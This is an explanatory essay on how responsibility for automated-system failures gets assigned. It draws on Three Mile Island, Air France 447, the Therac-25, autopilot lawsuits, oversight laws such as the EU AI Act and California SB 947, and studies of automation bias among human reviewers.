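# Who answers for an automated system's failure: human overseers, liability sponges and the responsibility gap

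## What do "liability sponge" and "responsibility gap" mean?

Automated systems fly aircraft, steer cars, read medical scans and help decide who receives a public benefit. The organisations that run them usually keep an overseer, whatever the job title, to monitor the system, approve its outputs, correct it or stop it. When the system fails and someone is harmed, critics tend to make one of two complaints. Some say the overseer is a liability sponge, meaning she takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Others say there is a responsibility gap, meaning nobody is responsible. People can make both complaints about the same accident, even though they sound like opposites, and much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible".

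In a hypothetical case, a city buys a program that checks housing-benefit claims and recommends which payments to stop. The city's rules require an employee to approve each recommendation before a payment stops. Marta, one of the reviewers, has about a minute for each case. One morning the program adds a stranger's wages to a claimant's file because the two men share a name and a year of birth, and it recommends stopping the claimant's payments. Marta's screen shows the income total and the recommendation, but not the employer's record, which has an address that doesn't match the claimant's and would have revealed the mistake. She approves the recommendation, and the claimant loses his benefit and, two months later, his flat.

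### Five meanings of "responsible"

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate the senses of "responsibility" using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The most general sense is causal responsibility. To establish it, they suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The bad match, the rule that an approval stops the payment, and Marta's click were together enough to cut off the money, but no two of them were enough without the third. The click was therefore a cause, as were the bad match and the vendor's choice of the loose matching rule behind it. The test does not rank causes, so Porter and colleagues can avoid arguing over which one mattered most.

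Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Marta's job is to catch errors, and she missed one. But an employer can assign a role badly, and Porter and colleagues give four criteria for judging the assignment: the role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Marta's role fails the third, since the evidence she needed was not on her screen. It probably fails the fourth too, because a target of sixty cases an hour conflicts with reviewing each one carefully.

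Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In common-law countries, the standard route to compensation is negligence, which has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The evicted man might never sue Marta, since vicarious liability makes an employer answerable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Where strict liability for defective products applies, a manufacturer can also be liable without proof of fault. The law can therefore hold a blameless party liable or fail to hold a blameworthy one liable.

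Moral blameworthiness is a matter of whether someone deserves resentment, reproach or a demand for an apology. Accountability, the remaining sense, is a duty to explain oneself and face the consequences. Marta's manager is accountable for the one-minute limit even though he never saw the file. Marta is accountable for her click, and "I had a minute, and this is all the screen showed me" may be a complete answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often run responsibility together with liability and so lose sight of this answerability. (Usage varies: Porter and colleagues keep "moral accountability" for deserving blame, which is narrower.)

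Blameworthiness has the most demanding conditions. The control condition requires that the person could have influenced the outcome. Porter and colleagues require that she could *practically* have chosen not to cause it, for instance because she was not under duress. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Marta had a reject button, so she formally had control, but it is less clear that she could practically have used it, since nothing on the screen gave her a reason to pick this case out of the hundreds she saw that day. She knew that a stopped payment can cost someone a home, but not that the wages belonged to another man, and she had no way to find out in the minute she had. On this account, a person who meets both conditions deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or of a reasonable standard of care for others.

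Slightly different facts would change the verdict. Suppose one more click would have opened the employer's record, the city had trained her to open it, and she approved forty cases in a row while reading messages on her phone. She would then have had control and should have known, so blaming her would be fair. The vendor's loose matching rule would still have contributed to the error. As Porter and colleagues say, the answers are often matters of degree, and an individual may bear some of the fault without bearing all of it.

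These senses also depend on one another. Being a cause is necessary for negligence and moral blame but not sufficient for either, which people easily forget. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame. Not everything can be responsible in every sense. The benefit program can be a cause and have tasks, but it has no duties and deserves no blame, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. An institution such as the city or the vendor can carry both legal and moral responsibility.

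### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe an overseer's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. Marta is *in* the loop because a person must approve the output before it takes effect. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* traces the idea to Second World War cybernetics and notes that even a click on "OK" counts as human input. Its example is a Tesla design of the time in which the car would plan a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and the driver would approve it by pressing the turn signal.

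A person *on* the loop, such as an airline pilot with the autopilot engaged, watches while the system acts and can step in. Their control depends on having enough time to do so. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of aircraft autopilots and car cruise control, Elish and Hwang (2015) quote US certification standards, which require the design to allow a delay between the pilot recognising a malfunction and starting to correct it. The delay is three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported those figures.

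When people are *out of* the loop, nobody approves the action or watches closely enough to stop it. If the city let its program end payments automatically and heard appeals afterwards, people would still set the rules beforehand and repair the damage later, but no one would catch a bad match before it caused a missed rent payment.

The three labels indicate where a person stands in the sequence but little about how much that person can do there. A supervisor on the loop who has a reliable alarm and an hour to respond has more control than Marta, who is in the loop. The Quartz article likewise complains that in cars and cockpits, the human in the loop takes on responsibility out of proportion to their real-time control.

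### Sponges, sinks and crumple zones

The phrase "liability sponge" appears in the May 2015 version of Elish and Hwang's report, which the New York research institute Data & Society first published that February. After reviewing court cases, regulations and accident findings, Elish and Hwang write that the human operator often becomes a "liability sponge", absorbing the liability for actions that were spread across the whole system. They put the phrase in quotation marks and do not claim to have invented it, and it may well be older.

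The term "moral crumple zone" soon appeared alongside "liability sponge". The Quartz article, which its own references date to the summer of 2015, uses both terms. So does the abstract of a conference talk Madeleine Clare Elish gave in April 2016, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. She posted the paper behind the talk online that same month, as Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, and revised it for a journal three years later. The journal version focuses on the crumple zone and mentions the sponge only in a parenthesis, but MIT Technology Review still used "liability sponge" to explain her argument.

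A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the brunt of the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The person thereby protects the technology's reputation. She adds that this can happen by accident or by intention, and that it involves more than scapegoating, because the system appears faultless while the operator looks like the faulty part.

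The two terms overlap, but "liability sponge" fits best where the burden is legal: damages, a conviction, or a lost licence. Elish's article deals mainly with public perceptions of fault and leaves theories of legal liability aside, so a person can be in a moral crumple zone without going to court. Marta would be an example if the newspapers had named her and no one had sued her. A later variant, "liability sink", also refers to the legal problem. Porter and colleagues take it from research on clinicians who use AI advice, and say the problem arises because the nearest human is often the easiest party to sue.

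Neither term implies that the person is innocent. A liability sponge absorbs liability for a failure that *others had more power to prevent*, but the person may have had some power to prevent it too. The careless Marta, phone in hand, could deserve part of the blame and still bear the vendor's part as well.

### How a gap can turn into a sponge

A responsibility gap is a harm that it seems someone should answer for, although no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Marta's original case is not a responsibility gap, because several people could have prevented the mistake. It would be one if the vendor had tested its matching rule thoroughly, the city had given reviewers all the time they wanted, and Marta had opened every record, but the two men's files had agreed in every field through a coincidence nobody could have foreseen. The claimant would still lose his home. No one would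 look for a culprit if a flood had taken it, but here an office made a decision about him, so people would still expect someone to answer for it even though no one meets the conditions.

Philosophers disagree about how often, if ever, this happens. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would create such gaps. Porter and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. They write that unless responsibility can simply disappear, it must trace back to the people and institutions around the system, however laborious the tracing. The law could close the financial part of the gap with a strict-liability rule, which would make the city compensate the man without a finding of fault. That would still leave open whether anyone deserves blame.

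The problem of many hands is a different difficulty, and it fits the original story well. An engineer at the vendor loosened the matching rule to catch more fraud, a designer left the employer's address off the screen, a procurement officer skipped the trial run, a manager set the one-minute limit, and Marta clicked. Each of the five can say with some truth that their contribution would have done no harm without the other four. There is plenty of responsibility here, but it is hard to divide fairly, and sometimes it is hard even to find out who did what. Porter and colleagues regard AI as a worse case of this older problem because so many people influence how a system behaves.

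To an outsider, a problem of many hands can look like a responsibility gap. In the first week after the eviction, the city says it relied on the program. The vendor replies that the program only makes recommendations and that a city employee approves every one. Nobody seems to be responsible. Then the man's lawyer asks who stopped the payments, and the only name in the approval log is Marta's. The city disciplines her and announces that it has dealt with the error.

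She has now become the liability sponge, the person wrongly held responsible when no one seemed to be. Elish likewise puts the gap first. Her term "crumple zone" describes how operators "absorb" responsibility once gaps in accountability have arisen, but does not explain why those gaps arise. Porter and colleagues suggest that responsibility so often falls on the person nearest the harm because observers can see that person's failure to intervene most easily, and because that person was meant to be the last safeguard. They also note that everyone upstream benefits, since they can avoid sanction while attention stays on the operator.

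If the engineer's old email warning about false matches turns up in an archive a year later, there was never a responsibility gap. The search for who was responsible had ended too early, partly because Marta had already been punished.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

These worries predate the current wave of machine learning. According to the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was arguing by 1994 that a computerized society systematically undermines responsibility. Her 1996 article "Accountability in a Computerized Society" describes four barriers to accountability: the involvement of many people ("many hands"), bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it.

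Her example of many hands was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation-therapy machine involved in six known accidents with massive overdoses in the 1980s. As Elish recounts, so many people had a part in it, from programmers to company executives, that the responsibility of key individuals became hard to see. Bugs are a barrier because, if everyone accepts them as a fact of life, nobody asks whether more careful work would have prevented a particular one.

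Blaming the computer has a similar effect. When the Therac-25 deaths reached the newspapers in 1986, a *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake". The computer was a cause, but it cannot explain itself or face consequences, and a reader who stops at the headline won't learn about the people who wrote and tested the software. The fourth barrier is that companies claim full property rights in their programs while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. In Marta's city, the vendor might keep its matching rule as a trade secret and sign a contract that makes the buyer responsible for every consequence.

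All four barriers shift responsibility away from the people who make and sell a system, and none of them protects the person overseeing it. Elish stresses that each barrier depends on development practices and social attitudes, which people can change.

Nissenbaum returned to the four barriers with three co-authors (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) to look for new difficulties that data-driven systems create. One of these concerns the knowledge condition. Investigators could trace the Therac-25 overdoses to an error in the software. But Porter and colleagues point out that engineers who train a machine-learning system do not give it a full set of explicit instructions, so they are less certain what it will do. Developers, too, may therefore have some justification for saying they could not have known.

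## How does blame for a system's failure settle on its operator?

Marta's city quickly found someone to blame because its approval log held only one name. Elish based her account of the moral crumple zone on real accidents, mainly the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She doesn't dispute that the operators made serious mistakes in both, but she argues that public attention stayed on those mistakes and was slow to turn to the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped the operators' situation.

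### What the operators at Three Mile Island could see

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Pennsylvania plant were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. But a worker had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. Meanwhile, a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain away.

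According to Elish, the control room had no direct reading of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were still running. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

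Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May an Associated Press story opened with the claim that operators had made a small accident much worse because they "could not tell what was happening". Only at the end did the article give the reason, which was that control rooms were often poorly designed. Much of the coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The managers had decisions of their own to answer for. They had kept the reactor running even though the clogging had caused trouble for weeks, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

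The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at the wider system, and one of its main recommendations was that designers pay more attention to how people read and use control panels. But its members also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later, a journalist in a PBS documentary still told viewers that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

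He may well have been right about the pumps, but the plant would also have been fine if the relief valve had closed, or if the managers had stopped the reactor to deal with the clogging. The statement about the operators singles them out only if we have already decided to take everything else for granted.

### Four and a half minutes on Flight 447

Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its Airbus A330 was a fly-by-wire aircraft, meaning that the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. Normally the computers block any command that would take the plane outside safe flying conditions, but they need good sensor data to do that.

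Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed, so it disconnected. The flight computers switched to a mode called Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control but removes the protection against a stall, and an alarm alerted the crew to the change. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled his stick back, which raised the nose, and a stall warning sounded. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling back.

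The plane's angle of attack, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 23, past the 10 at which a stall begins. The other pilot tried to take over, but neither pilot of an A330 can feel the other's movements through his own stick, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back and neither knew it. Little more than a minute had passed since the switch to Alternate Law, and the plane was still above 30,000 feet, high enough to recover.

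The angle then rose to 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, only to stop when he wrongly raised the nose. The captain had returned to the cockpit by then, but he could not work out what was happening either. The plane hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the tubes froze, killing everyone on board.

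Search teams recovered the flight recorders in 2011, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report the next year. The investigators concluded that the frozen tubes had started the sequence and that the crew's responses had ultimately led to the crash. They also listed poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and insufficient training among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's story emphasised the crew's "total loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on this aircraft. AP had found in its own investigation that Airbus had known of trouble with this type of tube since at least 2002.

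In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish noted that the early reports also missed how automation may have contributed to the pilots' mistakes. Modern pilots rarely fly by hand at that altitude or in such weather because the autopilot nearly always does it, and skills fade without practice. She contrasted the coverage with 1986 press about an earlier Airbus, the A320, in which an aviation expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". She credits automation with much of the improvement in air safety, but objects that people treat the machine as the better pilot until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to do better in the worst conditions.

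### Why a failed handover counts as pilot error

Elish's explanation is partly psychological and cultural. People overrate machines, and journalists need a culprit for their stories. But she also describes how regulators' approval of equipment shifts blame to operators, which would happen even if every journalist were careful.

US regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment. The pilot must be able to disengage it quickly or overpower it, and is allowed three seconds to respond if it malfunctions in cruise. Suppose an autopilot loses its airspeed data, disconnects, sounds its alarm and leaves the pilot those three seconds. It has worked as the certification standard requires. If the startled pilot then misreads the situation and crashes, the failure lies somewhere in the exchange between pilot and autopilot, but no certificate covers that exchange. Because the autopilot met its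 standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can still be found to have failed.

Under a second rule, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The wording stayed the same for decades while computers took over more of the flying. There is a good argument for such a rule, since a crew in an emergency needs to know who decides. But having the authority to decide doesn't guarantee that the pilot can succeed. According to Elish and Hwang, the rule makes pilots responsible if they use the autopilot, leave it off, use it wrongly, or act on false information it gave them.

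The mechanism is persuasive, but it fits flight 447 less well than Elish suggests. The three-second figure comes from guidance for small aircraft, which doesn't cover the A330, and 14 CFR 91.3 is an American rule, while this was a French airline flying from Brazil to France. The BEA's investigators named the sensors, the system feedback and the training as well as the crew, so it is too strong to say that only the pilot could have malfunctioned. The limits of certification did not restrict their inquiry, but certification does make pilot error the default explanation when nobody looks further.

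That default is older than the modern autopilot. Elish and Hwang describe a Lockheed Electra whose engines both failed shortly after take-off in 1934. Federal investigators named pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. They also found that the fuel gauge had not worked adequately and that supervisors had put the plane into service without finding out how fast it burned fuel, but listed these only as contributing errors. Automation has since made operators easier to blame by adding designers and programmers whom no one sees at the scene.

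Official statistics show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, attributed most American carrier accidents between 1978 and 1990 to pilot or crew error. Automation increased over those years and flying became safer. If better equipment eliminates mechanical failures faster than human ones, the human share of the remaining accidents will rise even when investigators get every case right, so the high share doesn't prove that anyone misplaced the blame. The accident investigator Jerome Lederer argued in 1974 that "pilot error" explains very little and proposed more useful categories, such as error induced by the design of the aircraft. His scheme would have included the fuel-gauge problem in the explanation from the start.

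### Who lost the autopilot lawsuits

In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under the control of a program on punched cards. *Time* magazine reported that most of the crew had little to do and played cards and read books. Elish and Hwang reviewed court cases from the 1950s on and found that as machines took over flying, their makers mostly did not take on more of the liability for crashes.

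Some suits went against the airline. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, an autopilot malfunction threw the plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. Mechanics had replaced one of the autopilot's components only the day before. A jury found that the airline had taken due care, but a California appeals court reversed the verdict in 1968 because it was for the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. (Elish and Hwang call this strict liability. It is a little weaker than that, since the airline could still have escaped by proving its point.)

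More often the argument was about how the pilot had used the autopilot or failed to use it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed while landing in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the plaintiffs blamed the air traffic controllers' instructions. The court held that the pilot had caused the crash by misusing his instruments and leaving the autopilot off, when it would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, a court blamed a pilot for flying into cloud without his autopilot on. Because planes now had autopilots, courts could find pilots negligent for flying by hand.

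Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang in 2015 that plaintiffs very rarely beat autopilot makers in court. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), which followed an airliner's crash into a mountain, the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without noticing because the switch had no guard. Bendix, which made the autopilot, won. Its manual had warned that someone might operate the switch by accident, and the court reasoned that this warning was itself a kind of guard. Plaintiffs with good evidence could still win. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because the evidence showed that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned. But a crash usually destroys that sort of evidence, and electronic faults leave less trace than mechanical ones.

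These cases are few, and Elish and Hwang themselves call the early ones mixed. The defendants were mainly airlines, manufacturers and, in Klein's case, the government. A finding that the pilot was negligent usually mattered because it cleared another defendant or made the airline pay. The cases are decent evidence that liability tended to stay with the people operating the aircraft rather than move to its designers. They are much weaker evidence that individual pilots bore the liability for other people's failures, as the term "liability sponge" suggests.

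### When the manufacturer gets the blame

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine. When a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, a software error made the machine deliver radiation while its display showed that it had delivered none, so the technician would give the dose again. As at Three Mile Island, a person at the controls had set off the accident each time, but the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer and the press blamed the computer.

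Elish gives several reasons why no crumple zone formed around the Therac-25's technicians. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the news coverage, and by then months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who complained of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong, and a stall warning sounded in the Air France cockpit. Finally, the Therac-25 did not do what its designers intended, while Elish says the other two systems did.

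The last reason is the weakest, since a jammed valve and frozen sensors are hardly part of anyone's intended design. She seems to mean that the automation responded to those faults as its designers had planned, and the accident happened anyway. That reading leads to a narrower but more useful prediction, that operators are most exposed to blame when the accident is sudden and public, when they could see that something was wrong, and when investigators can't point to a single defect.

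We can't tell from four or five accidents, chosen to illustrate a concept, how often blame settles on operators this way, and Elish doesn't claim that we can. She extends the argument to cars with the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Her evidence about public perceptions is mostly American, and she wrote only that such perceptions may carry over into official reports and legal decisions. For flight 447 there is now a good deal of evidence on that point, because the French courts continued to work on the case long after she published.

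### How the French courts changed their minds

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter. They had to prove that the companies had been negligent and that the negligence had caused the crash (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *France court finds Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter*). In April 2023 the Paris criminal court acquitted both companies. The judges found negligence and recognised that the companies were liable under civil law (Boursorama, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2026). But they held that nobody had shown a certain causal link to the crash.

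The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed against the acquittal. Zougmore (2026) reported in *Crash du Rio-Paris : Air France et Airbus condamnés en appel* that at the second trial, in autumn 2025, they called for convictions despite the pilots' errors. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court called them "solely and entirely responsible". It held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines and crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for the problem or inform them adequately.

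Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* reported the same day that both companies had announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. That court does not appear to have ruled yet, so the convictions are not final.

Both courts found the companies at fault, but they disagreed, mainly about causation. The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots' actions took place. In her view, a pilot's mistake doesn't break the causal link between the companies' failures and the crash if those failures helped cause the mistake.

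Blame does not always start with the operator and shift to wider causes as inquiries continue. The American coverage that Elish criticises appeared three years after the crash and summarised an official report that had named several causes. The companies were acquitted fourteen years after the crash. At Three Mile Island, experts had described the wider causes within months, yet the simpler story of operator error survived for decades. Time helped in the French case because people could find the recorders, establish what the companies had known and argue about it in court. But it also took people willing to keep asking about the period before the pilots touched the controls, above all the victims' families, who persisted for seventeen years.

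The later verdict is not obviously more accurate in every respect. The appeal court did not rule out piloting errors, yet the presiding judge said that the crew had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them". Both can be true, since the pilots' actions could be among the causes without being blameworthy if the crew lacked the training to know better. But Elish herself writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, and if she is right, the court may have been too generous. The court was not trying the pilots, who had died, and did not need to determine their share of the fault, so its ruling is much weaker evidence that they were blameless than that the companies were at fault.

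Even after the convictions, no individual designer or manager has had to answer for the crash. A Brazilian father who lost his son told AP that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case was against the companies. The fine came to a few minutes of either company's revenue, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted, although the damage to their reputations may be more serious.

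A second French case suggests that the appeal court's reasoning was not a one-off. On 28 September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of manslaughter over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. According to evidence summarised in Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d’Air Algérie : Swiftair condamnée à 225.000 euros d’amende*, the plane's anti-icing system had been off, ice built up on its sensors, the engines automatically lost power, and the crew did not respond properly before the plane stalled. The court convicted the company despite the apparent pilot error, because the captain had not had a proper check of his skills and the crew had not flown enough refresher flights after a long break, as HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* reported. It rejected some of the prosecution's claims about poor training. Swiftair could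 still appeal, and in 2016 a Spanish court had dismissed a case over the same crash.

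## Can overseers do what oversight laws ask of them?

The French courts that convicted Air France and Swiftair examined how each company had prepared its crew before a crash. Lawmakers in Europe and California now want organisations to prepare in advance by putting a capable person in charge of checking certain automated systems. They place the duties on organisations rather than on people like Marta. But they assume that a trained person who can reject a system's output will catch its mistakes, and much of the research suggests otherwise.

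### Who owes what

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which cover "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. If Marta's program counted as high-risk AI, the vendor would be the provider and the city the deployer.

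Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or miss what the system misses, without adequate checking. This is a modest goal, because a provider could plausibly meet it with a warning in the manual, whether or not anyone checks more carefully.

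Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. It also requires the deployer to give them the necessary support. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 creates a duty for the individual overseer. Marta would still have duties under her employment contract, and someone could still sue her for negligence, but a regulator enforcing these two articles would pursue the vendor or the city.

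For now it could pursue neither. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the duties of both providers and deployers, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. So no court has yet had to decide how much time or staff "effective" oversight requires.

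Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. This duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

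An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on every decision. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in outline and said, much as Marta's vendor did, that its customers made the decisions.

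The court rejected this argument. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Otherwise, the applicant would get an explanation from neither organisation, since the lender had made the decision but could not explain the score. The judges did not say how much independent checking would make such a refusal a human decision. But their reasoning suggests that Marta's click might not count as one if the city stops nearly every payment the program marks for stopping.

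California's SB 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

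National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute does not define "primarily", so there will probably be lawsuits over its meaning. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the output. The employer also pays the penalty of $500 per violation.

The reviewer has a veto and faces no penalty under the act. But the act sets no minimum for her training or review time. It bars retaliation against employees who report a violation or help enforce the law, but it isn't clear that this would protect a reviewer who simply declines to corroborate a dismissal her manager wants.

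### Seventy-two seconds a case

None of these laws limits how many cases one person may review in a day, and that number can matter more than anything the reviewer is shown on the screen. Suppose a reviewer has 400 cases in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each with no breaks, and the program is wrong in 2 per cent of them, or 8 cases. A proper check, with the employer's record open, takes six minutes, so she has time to check 80 of the 400 properly.

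If she picks the 80 at random, she finds on average a fifth of the errors, or 1.6 of the 8, and signs off on the other 6.4. She finds no errors on about one day in six, and all eight about once in half a million days. These figures assume that she never tires and never misses an error in a file she opens. Her approval log looks the same for the files she checked as for the 320 she approved unread.

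The city could have the program flag doubtful cases. If it flags 80, including 6 of the 8 errors, she can check them all and find all 6. If it flags 160, including 7 of the errors, she can check only half and will find 3.5 on average. The type of flag also matters. One based on the program's confidence might have missed Marta's case, since the program may have been quite confident in the false match. A flag for conflicting addresses would have caught it.

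If her load is cut from 400 cases to 200, she still does 80 checks and still finds 1.6 errors on average. The number of errors that go out under her signature falls from 6.4 to 2.4, but the city catches more errors overall only if somebody checks the 200 cases she no longer sees.

| Arrangement for 400 cases with 8 errors | Proper checks | Errors found, on average | Errors approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
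| One reviewer, random choice | 80 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| One reviewer, 80 flagged cases containing 6 errors | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| One reviewer, 160 flagged cases containing 7 errors | 80 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Two reviewers with 200 cases each, random choice | 160 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Five reviewers with 80 cases each | 400 | 8 | 0 |

In theory, five reviewers would solve the problem, but they might cost more than the program saves. The city would then have to decide whether it still wanted the program. With one reviewer, it can postpone that decision, because a human approves every case and the claimants bear the consequences of the missing checks.

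### What happens when people watch a reliable machine

Real reviewers do worse than the one in the table. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation so often puts people in this position. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. They also expect her to monitor a machine they installed because it does the job better than she does. Meanwhile, the skills she would need to take over fade from lack of use.

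*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments and found that people monitored automation poorly mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and novices did this, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. These findings cast doubt on whether a law can rely on overseers to "remain aware" of the bias.

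A lapse in monitoring can last several minutes. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for that long after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

Newer experiments measure how far wrong advice can mislead professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent correct when the suggestion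 was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. There was no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the planted errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

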